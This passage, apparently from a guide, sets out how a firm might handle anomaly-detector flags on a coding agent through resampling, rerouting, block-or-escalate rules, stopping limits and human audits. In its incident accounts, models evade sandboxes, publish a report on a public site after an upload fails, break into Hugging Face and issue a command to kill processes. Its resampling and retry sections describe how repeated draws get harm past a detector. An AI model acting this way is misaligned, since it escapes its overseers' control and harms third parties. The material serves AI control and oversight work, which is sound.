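In the last row, resampling does nothing. Every draw is harmful, so the system throws draws away until the detector misses one, and then it runs that one. A limit on redraws helps only partly. With at most three draws, a harmful action gets through 66% of the time, compared with 30% if the system blocks the first flagged draw, because each new draw gives the detector another chance to miss. (This assumes that the misses are independent. If the detector would flag this particular action every time, the redraws use up computing and change nothing.)

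The firm can't tell from its base rate which row it is in. Its 20 harmful tasks a day could be 20 in which the model was certain to do harm, or 20 out of 100 in which it had a one in five chance of doing harm. When an auditor confirms that a flagged action was harmful, the firm can get evidence by returning the model to the same point, generating 20 more draws without running any of them, and having someone read them. If about 4 are harmful, resampling could have helped. If all 20 are harmful, the firm should block such actions and find out why the model chooses them so consistently.

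### Flags that a new draw can't clear

Resampling also fails when the input causes the flag. The model reads the same files and instructions before every sample, so if an unfamiliar library makes its activations unusual, the next sample will probably look unusual too. In the earlier example, about 1,800 of the firm's 2,000 daily false alarms came from tasks that used new libraries or tools. Resampling would clear few of these, though it might clear most of the other 200.

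Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns users that a file, a search result or a stored memory can cause a classifier to flag a request, even if nothing they typed would. If the user goes back to the original model while the flagged request is still in the conversation, the same safeguard may intervene again. Editing the message often helps because it changes the classifier's input.

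If an operator resamples a flagged action three times and all three new samples get high anomaly scores, the cause is probably the context or a fixed tendency of the model, and someone should investigate. If all three get ordinary scores, something about the first sample was unusual. These results don't show whether the flagged action was harmful, but they help the auditor decide where to start.

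### Keeping the discarded draws

A system that resamples without recording the discarded draws loses its best evidence of how often the model proposes harmful actions. In the example with one harmful draw in five, it discards about 174 draws per 1,000 actions, about 164 of them harmful. An auditor who sees only the actions that ran will find about 70 harmful ones and conclude that the model proposes harmful actions 7% of the time, when the real figure is 20%.

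The firm should therefore save every discarded draw with its score, the context that led to it and the draw that replaced it. These draws should also count towards the daily flag rate. Otherwise, a model update that made harmful draws three times as common might hardly change the figures on the firm's dashboard.

Unlike an open block, resampling keeps the agent from learning that the system discarded a sample, so the agent can't respond by looking for a way around the detector. The user won't know either unless the firm tells them, which is another reason to keep the log.

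### Handing the request to another model

The system can also send the request to a different model instead of resampling from the same one. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this on a large scale to prevent misuse. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Claude Opus 5 for offensive cybersecurity work, such as writing an exploit, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. Users see a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of sending them to another model.

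Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a second model can answer requests that the first declines, if a company using the API has turned on fallback. The system records each attempt and names the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, it usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model, so that the customer doesn't pay for another predictable refusal. The user has to wait for the declined attempt before the second model's answer begins. If the second model is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal instead, so a surge of flags can cause requests to be blocked rather than rerouted.

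When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its classifiers sent high-risk traffic to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes. When a GPT-5.6 request needs an extra check, the user can wait for it to finish or retry on Luna, a faster, less capable model. OpenAI offers this choice partly because the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, which gets in the way of people doing harmless work.

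Routing has to be visible to users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison describes a huge outcry over this policy, tucked away in a system card. Anthropic apologised and, as Fortune (2026) reports, announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead. Apart from the question of honesty, users who don't know about a switch can't allow for a weaker answer or report the switch as a mistake, so the operator learns less about its false alarms.

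Even visible routing can make a model unsuitable for some jobs. Anthropic tells security workers to expect high fallback rates with Fable 5 and 5.1, and doesn't recommend these models for professional biology research.

In these systems, "more trusted" mostly means less able to help a malicious user. A firm worried about its agent's own behaviour needs a second model that is less likely to misbehave, which an older or weaker model may not be. With such a model, routing can do better than resampling. If the second model would act harmfully in only 1% of the situations in the resampling example, sending it the flagged cases would leave about 6.1% of actions harmful without stopping any work. If the first model acted harmfully in every draw, routing would leave 31% of actions harmful, while resampling would leave 100%.

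Passing flagged work to a second, weaker model doesn't help if a planted instruction in the input would mislead both models. The firm also needs a separate way to monitor the second model, because a detector fitted to the first model's activations won't work on it. Since most false alarms come from unfamiliar work, the weaker model would get many of the tasks that involve new libraries, which it may be least able to do well.

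### A rule for choosing the response

The choice depends on how much damage nobody could undo, what a delay would cost, and how likely the flag is to be correct. Let *L* be the lasting damage if a harmful action runs, *D* the cost of holding a harmless action until someone has reviewed it, and *p* the probability that a flagged action is harmful. Holding the action is worthwhile if

$$p\times L>(1-p)\times D$$

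At the threshold that gives 208 flags a day, 8 of them correct, there are 25 false flags for every correct one. The firm should therefore hold a flagged action if its lasting damage would be more than 25 times the cost of the delay. If holding a harmless action costs $50 of a programmer's time, the limit is $1,250 of damage. The system can let actions below that limit run and leave them for a later audit.

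Above the limit, the firm has to choose between blocking and escalating. Blocking a harmless action costs *B*, the value of the lost work. Escalating it costs $50 in delay and about $40 for the audit. The firm should therefore block if *B* is less than about $90, and escalate otherwise. This assumes reviewers recognise harm. If they miss some of it, blocking becomes more attractive.

Resampling suits actions below the limit and low-stakes actions that the system would otherwise block. The firm should resample only once and log the first sample. It shouldn't resample to get an irreversible action past the detector, or resample at all when experience shows that such flags rarely clear.

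The dollar figures below are invented, and a firm would have to replace them with its own:

| | Editing a scratch file | Changing production settings | Sending data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting damage if harmful | $5 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of holding a harmless action | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Value lost by blocking a harmless action | $20 | $500 | $60 |
| Response | Let it run | Escalate | Block |

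A bad edit to a scratch file does almost no lasting damage, because the file holds temporary work. Even if 90% of flags on such edits were correct, holding the edits would cost slightly more than it saved. On Anthropic's 0-to-10 severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0. The risk is mistaking another kind of file for a scratch file. If another program will execute the file, or if it contains the only copy of someone's notes, the firm should use the rule for a more serious action.

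**Changing production settings.** These settings control a service that customers are using. Anthropic rates deleting rows from a production database 7 on its scale. With $20,000 at stake, holding the change for review is worthwhile even if only one flag in 400 is correct. But the programmer may have asked for the change, in which case blocking it would waste useful work. The best reviewer is someone who knows the service. Auto mode blocks production deployments by default, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for this kind of work and checks each step by hand.

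The cost of delay can reverse this decision. If the service is already down and each half hour of downtime costs $10,000, the limit rises from $1,250 to $250,000, well above the $20,000 of possible damage. The firm should either save the old settings so it can restore them quickly and let the change run, or have someone on call who can decide within a minute.

**Sending data outside.** Once a file has reached another company's server, the firm can't get it back. Blocking does little harm, because a person who really needs to send the file can usually still do it. Anthropic treats data theft as a "hard deny", a category that auto mode should never approve, even if the user asks for it. In one session inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do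 next. The firm should save such a command and audit it the same day, since a correct flag is worth far more than the audit costs.

Messages to other people also deserve caution. An embarrassing email can't be unsent, and the dollar figures may miss the damage because it is hard to price. A platform engineer at Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, because he didn't want Claude to act on his behalf with another person.

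The firm doesn't need a flag for a few kinds of action. Claude Code users can list commands that always require a person's approval and others that must never run, and these rules apply before the classifier sees the command. The detector is more useful for the many actions in between, where asking a person every time would be too slow. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* similarly advises companies building agents for sensitive security work to deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person, and "fail closed", meaning that nothing runs if the review is unavailable. The coding firm could fail closed for irreversible actions but still allow changes to scratch files, so that a broken detector doesn't stop all work.

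The firm should estimate *p* from past audits of similar flags. Until it has those audits, it can decide mostly by how easily the action can be reversed.

### When repeated flags should stop the task

A rule for single actions isn't enough, because a blocked agent can propose the same harm in another form, which gives the detector another chance to miss it, just as a redraw does. Repeated flags are also stronger evidence than one. If false alarms were independent, with a false-positive rate of 1% per action and ten actions per task, three in a row would occur in about 8 tasks per million, or in one or two of the firm's 200,000 daily tasks.

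On unfamiliar work, though, three flags in a row may only mean that the task uses a new library. In either case, the system should stop running the detector on new attempts, because a misbehaving agent shouldn't get a fourth try and more flags won't help if the detector is unreliable on this kind of work.

Claude Code applies a simple version of this rule. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions manually. According to Anthropic's documentation, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, while the session total keeps growing until it reaches its limit. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action they are asked about. Users can't change either limit.

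Codex also stops after three denials in a row, but its other limit is ten denials in the last 50 reviews. An agent that has one action in ten blocked will reach Anthropic's limit of twenty blocks after about 200 actions, but will usually stay below OpenAI's, which requires one denial in five. However, a long, harmless session with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would also reach Anthropic's limit, after about 5,000 checked actions. A rolling window avoids that problem but is slower to detect a low, steady rate of real attempts. A firm could use both, with a session limit that grows with the number of actions.

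When an agent reaches the limit, Codex ends its current turn, while Claude Code asks the user. In automated runs that have no way to ask anyone, the action at the limit doesn't go ahead, but the agent keeps working. That may be acceptable for a job that only writes a report. If the agent can change production systems, the firm should end the run itself and save its state so that a person can resume it.

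The count should include only cases where the detector judged the action unsafe. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Claude Code doesn't count a denial that occurs because another safety check blocked the classifier's request. If the firm's detector crashed and every action failed, counting those failures would record thousands of tasks as misbehaving.

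A limit of three flags in a row is too high for actions that could do irreversible harm. If the detector catches 70% of attempts, an agent that keeps trying to send out the same passwords has about a 66% chance of succeeding before it reaches that limit. The firm should stop the task at the first flag on such an action. It can let the agent continue much longer when the work is unfamiliar but reversible. Anthropic notes that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks information, and that adding the destination to a trusted list can solve the problem. Whoever adds it should first check that it is trustworthy.

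### When to stop more than the task

When flags in several tasks share a cause, the firm should stop the smallest thing that contains it, such as one customer's account, one tool or one version of the model. OpenAI's controls on cybersecurity misuse work this way. An account with many recent flags may face extra checks on every request for a time, and beyond certain thresholds OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access. If a company gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned. Otherwise, the whole company may lose access. The coding firm will want to put similar labels on its own tasks in advance.

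Sometimes a flagged action comes from a general tendency of the model. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions said to post them to GitHub. The model followed the public instructions, spending an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. Blocking that one upload would have left the model just as persistent in every other session. OpenAI paused all internal use of the model, built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added the monitor that reads whole sequences.

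Confirmed harm is a better reason to stop a deployment than a large number of flags, since one customer's new library can add 400 flags in a day. If the firm's audits normally confirm about 8 harmful tasks a day, and these are unrelated, a day with 20 or more would occur by chance about once in eleven years. A limit of 20 would therefore cause few needless pauses. One confirmed case of serious harm, such as an agent deliberately breaking out of its sandbox, should be enough to pause that version of the model until someone understands why it happened.

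The firm needs to set these limits before an incident, because during one the pressure is to keep the agent running. Stopping it disrupts work immediately and visibly, while each flag, taken alone, has a plausible innocent explanation. A team that picks its limit after seeing the flags can always pick one slightly higher. If nobody has agreed on what to do about an unresolved alarm, the agent will probably keep running while people discuss it.

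In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule for flags that remain unresolved. It applies to training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to be issued, so an agent could continue for an hour, and the pause still depends on people following the rule. For an agent that can send out data in seconds, OpenAI would do better to have the system pause automatically and give the teams 30 minutes to decide whether to restart.

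The rule should also state who can restart the deployment and what evidence they need. Before restoring limited access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since. A replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, so a firm that uses this test should run each situation many times and count how often the model misbehaves as well as how often the monitor intervenes.

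## Running the human audit

A human auditor has to decide whether a flag was correct before anyone can release a held command or restart a paused model. A text monitor can identify the suspicious step, but a Mahalanobis distance of 40 shows only that the model's activations were far from the trusted average. The auditor still has to find out whether anything went wrong and, if so, what.

### What belongs in the audit file

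The auditor needs the full transcript, including the files the agent read, the results of its commands and any draws the system discarded. The flagged action alone is often not enough, because an agent can spread a harmful plan over steps that each look fine. The auditor should read the agent's own explanations last, because they might persuade a person to approve a harmful action, just as they might a text monitor.

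The file should also show the trusted tasks whose activations are closest to those of the flagged task. If they involve similar work in a more familiar programming language, the language is a likely cause of the flag. If they are unrelated to the flagged task, the trusted set probably lacks this kind of work. The most worrying result is a trusted task with almost the same text as the flagged task's but very different activations, because a text monitor would miss this kind of case.

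The third item is a breakdown of the score. A Mahalanobis distance splits into separate contributions:

$$s^2=\sum_i z_i^2$$

Each *zᵢ* is the number of standard deviations the case lies from the trusted average along one of a set of uncorrelated directions. In the earlier example with two activations, the case (13, 7) scored 6.7. Its *z* is 0 along the direction in which both activations rise together and 6.7 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, so the second direction accounts for the whole score. The firm can then show the auditor which trusted tasks lie furthest out in that direction, to hint at what the direction represents. In a real model, it may represent a mixture of things that nobody can name.

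An auditor who suspects a cause can test it. If the obscure library seems responsible, the firm can rerun the model on the same task with a familiar library instead, without executing any commands, and see whether the score drops. A drop supports the explanation but doesn't show that the task was safe, because replacing the library may also have removed a malicious instruction hidden in its documentation.

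Finally, the auditor needs to know which systems the agent can reach, where the action would send data and whether anyone could undo the result. Facts like these helped auto mode's classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A human auditor who doesn't know that a repository is public could easily make the same mistakes.

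### The auditor's share of the detection rate

The system finds a harmful task only if the detector flags it and the auditor recognises it. If the detector flags 40% of harmful tasks and auditors recognise 80% of those, the system's detection rate is

$$0.40\times0.80=0.32$$

The firm would therefore find 6 or 7 of its 20 harmful tasks a day. The next table shows how much this number depends on the auditors, with and without the second check described earlier.

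| Auditors recognise | Detector alone (40%) | Detector and second check (72%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 58% |
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 13.6% | 5% | 10% |

As with the second check, the rate that matters is how often auditors recognise harm in flagged harmful tasks. Suppose that 6 of the 8 harmful tasks flagged each day contain visible harm, which auditors recognise 90% of the time, and the other 2 look ordinary, so auditors recognise only 10% of them. Auditors then recognise 70% of the flagged harmful tasks on average, and the system's detection rate is 28%.

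Longer audits should raise the auditors' rate, but they leave time for fewer audits. Ten auditors working eight hours have 4,800 minutes a day. In this invented example, the firm audits only as many of the highest-scoring tasks as it has time for:

| Minutes per audit | Audits a day | Detector flags | Auditors recognise | System detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 400 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 24 | 200 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
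| 48 | 100 | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |

The best length for an audit depends on how quickly accuracy improves with time, which the firm can measure by giving auditors cases with known answers under different time limits. The firm could also vary the length between audits. Spending five minutes on each of 200 flags takes 1,000 minutes, which leaves enough time for 79 audits of 48 minutes. But a five-minute audit encourages quick approval, which people do very badly, so the firm should allow it only for reversible actions with a familiar cause.

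### People who approve commands

The 13.6% in the first table comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them use Claude Code in a test environment, where they approved or refused commands as they worked. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

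The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. They also caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused 6, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic ran this study in support of its own product, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones either side would have refused. The testers were also not working on their own code. More importantly, approving routine prompts is different from auditing flagged cases. A tester had little reason to suspect the next prompt, whereas an auditor opens a task because a detector has flagged it, and has 24 minutes to study it. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of an auditor's accuracy. The decline over a session is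 more worrying, because an auditor who sees 25 false flags for every correct one could also get into the habit of clearing flags.

Anthropic's data from real sessions also supports this. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

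People seem to look harder at a whole proposal than at a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of that gap must be because plans give people more to disagree with, but it is still a reason to show the auditor what the agent was trying to achieve instead of one line of code with "approve" and "reject" beneath it.

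### Searching for something rare

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of the rare-target conditions, 2% to 5% of pictures had a target. The coding firm's audit queue is in the same range, with 8 harmful tasks among 208. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects.

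Signal detection theory separates ability from reluctance. It measures ability as

$$d'=z(\text{detection rate})-z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose a searcher misses 7% of targets and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other pictures, which gives a *d′* of 3.1. If the same searcher becomes reluctant enough to miss 30%, *d′* stays at 3.1 and false reports fall to about 0.5%. A team leader who looked only at false reports would think that the searcher had improved.

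Caruso and colleagues found that reluctance grew more when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The shift was large on average, but smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished.

Inattention may matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter shifts and a change of work between audits would help more than changing what auditors expect. The firm can try both. All of these experiments use pictures that take seconds to search, so their percentages won't carry over to 24-minute audits. Still, auditors probably also become reluctant when most flags are false.

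### Planting known harmful cases

If people miss rare targets partly because they don't expect any, adding known harmful cases to the queue should help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with students who searched for letters among similar shapes. (A "probe trial" is a picture with a planted target, unrelated to probes on activations.) In the fourth experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary pictures. Adding 50 pictures with planted letters raised detection in the ordinary pictures from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false reports stayed below 2%.

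Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared in 80% of the planted pictures. Its detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the other letter's rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that the researchers never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the commonly planted letter, which may explain these results.

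This is a serious limitation for anomaly detection, because a firm buys the detector to find harm that nobody has listed. If it plants only password thefts, it will probably get auditors who are good at spotting password thefts. The firm should plant as many kinds of harm as it can, including some with no sign in the text, and tell auditors the answer right after each planted case. In Becker and colleagues' data, this feedback seemed to help most with the less common letter. Giving it doesn't conflict with Caruso and colleagues' findings, because auditors always learn from feedback on a planted case that there was something to find.

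Planted cases also leave less time for real ones. A quarter of the students' pictures had planted letters. If a quarter of the coding firm's audits were planted cases, it would audit 150 real flags a day instead of 200. At the students' detection rates, its auditors would recognise about 4.3 harmful tasks a day instead of 5.3. Even if fewer planted cases worked equally well, a firm using more than about 15 a day would recognise fewer harmful tasks than if it used none.

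Not every study finds a benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms.

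The better reason to plant cases is to measure the auditors. Airports do this with software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real luggage. Under European Union rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

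That figure may overstate performance, because screeners can learn to spot fake images instead of weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that about 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat added to a bag.

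The coding firm should therefore build its planted cases from real incidents or from a copy of its model fine-tuned to misbehave, with a genuine anomaly score and nearest examples. Ten a day would give 300 results in 30 days. If the team recognised 240, its true rate would probably be between 75% and 84%. Each of the ten auditors would have only 30 results, and for one who recognised 24, the range would be 61% to 92%. Thirty results are enough to notice a struggling auditor but not to rank the others. The firm also needs a private list of planted cases so that nobody counts one as a real incident or wakes an engineer over it.

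### An escalation ladder

One auditor should settle most flags, but a few need someone with more knowledge or authority. OpenAI's text monitor for its internal coding agents, which the company described in March 2026, is a useful model. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of trajectories (records of what agents did) in five months, and these went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. The highest severity level, which no real conversation reached, is for cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan. OpenAI sends more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes.

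That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read them all. The invented firm's detector produces about 200 flags a day from a similar amount of traffic. But OpenAI's monitor reads text, including the agent's written reasoning, so its figures don't predict how many alerts an anomaly detector would raise.

By August 2026, OpenAI had added a first stage in which classifiers read a monitored model's internal activations on every token it generated. The classifiers pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing than the last, and staff see the most serious cases. OpenAI doesn't describe these classifiers as anomaly detectors, but the same order of stages would suit anomaly detectors too.

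A ladder for the coding firm might look like this:

| Who decides | Time allowed | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | Seconds | The action |
| Auditor | 24 minutes | The task |
| Specialist in security or in the customer's system | The same day, or at once for irreversible actions | The customer's account or the tool |
| Incident lead on call | 30 minutes | The model version |

An escalation process fails if nobody escalates the case. On June 27, 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity in its research environment. OpenAI later reported that responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and that on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. About two weeks later, agents in such evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before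 Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the June alert among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The responders correctly identified where the activity came from but, at least in hindsight, were wrong to treat that as a reason to let it continue. Auditors of anomaly flags will often be tempted to make the same mistake, because finding the cause takes most of the effort and feels like an answer. For example, an auditor might find that a score was high because the agent was using a new library, and still not know what the agent did with it.

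Information also failed to reach the people who could act. A second alert on July 5 led OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline. Agents had been using the service to exchange messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. Until then, OpenAI had monitored written reasoning mainly in internal coding, not research. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is sceptical of such monitoring, because a system that can detect a problem in one trajectory can't necessarily raise a usable alert across millions.

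### What a count of alerts leaves out

A monitor's alerts don't show how many harmful tasks it missed. If the coding firm's auditors confirm 8 harmful tasks a day from the alerts, the monitor might be catching 40% of 20 harmful tasks or 10% of 80. A falling count could mean that the model is behaving better or that the detector has stopped working.

Even a count of zero is weak evidence if we don't know the monitor's detection rate. If a monitor catches a share *d* of some kind of misbehaviour and has raised no alerts about it, we can be 95% confident that the expected number of cases was below about 3/*d*. This limit is 3 for a perfect monitor and 30 for one that catches 10% of cases, and there is no limit for a monitor that can't detect the behaviour at all. OpenAI's count of zero at the highest severity level is reassuring only to the extent that its monitor would detect scheming.

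Learning about misses requires cases with known answers. Many of OpenAI's moderate alerts came from its own tests, and the share of those tests that raised no alert would be much more informative than the total number of alerts. The coding firm can get a similar figure by sending some planted cases through the detector instead of placing them straight in the audit queue. If it sends 100 in a month and auditors recognise 32, the detector and auditors together probably catch between 23% and 42% of that kind of harm.

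### Verdicts and who acts on them

Auditors need more verdicts than "harmful" and "harmless" for an anomaly flag, because they may be satisfied with the action and still not know why the activations were unusual.

| Verdict | What happens to the task | What the detector's maintainers do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the user didn't ask for it | The auditor stops it and escalates | Add it to the known harmful cases and use it to train a probe |
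| Harmful, at the user's request | The auditor stops it and tells the misuse team | Store it separately, since the model may have been working normally |
| Harmless, with a known cause | The auditor releases it | Record the cause and consider the task for the trusted set |
| Apparently harmless, with an unknown cause | The auditor releases it if it is reversible and escalates it if not | Keep it out of the trusted set and look for similar flags |
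| Undecided | A specialist takes over | Wait for the specialist |

Most firms would be tempted to leave out the fourth verdict. Without it, auditors will record unexplained flags as harmless, and the maintainers may then train the detector to ignore them. A dozen unexplained flags in the same direction deserve an investigation even if each task looks fine.

Auditors should judge what an action would have done as well as what it did. In OpenAI's tests of its long-running model, the new safeguards missed a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it could run, and OpenAI rated the incident low in severity. That rating fairly describes the damage, but for someone maintaining a detector, the attempt is the same misbehaviour as a command that worked.

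Some verdicts will be wrong, and because most flags are false, wrong verdicts of "harmful" can add up. Suppose auditors recognise 80% of harmful tasks and wrongly condemn 2% of harmless ones. From 8 harmful and 200 harmless tasks, they will report about 10 harmful ones a day, and 4 of those reports will be mistaken. If *k* of *n* audited tasks get a harmful verdict, *r* is the share of harmful tasks that auditors recognise and *e* is the share of harmless tasks that they wrongly condemn, the true number is about

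$$h=\frac{k-ne}{r-e}$$

With *k* = 10.4, *n* = 208, *r* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.02, this gives 8. The firm can estimate *r* from planted harmful cases and *e* from planted harmless ones. It should also have a second person read every task judged harmful, which adds about ten audits a day. A second reading of all 208 would use the whole audit budget.

An auditor who finds serious harm should be able to stop the task without asking anyone, and the incident lead should be able to pause the model version without waiting for a meeting. Restarting should require two people, at least one of whom isn't responsible for the product's revenue or release date. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond soon enough.

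Auditors should report confirmed harm to the detector's maintainers the same day and can send their other verdicts weekly. Each record should include the versions of the model, detector and trusted set, because a score of 40 may mean something different after the next update. The maintainers should also tell auditors which causes of flags they have tried to fix, because auditors will be the first to notice if a fix didn't work and flags for that cause keep arriving.
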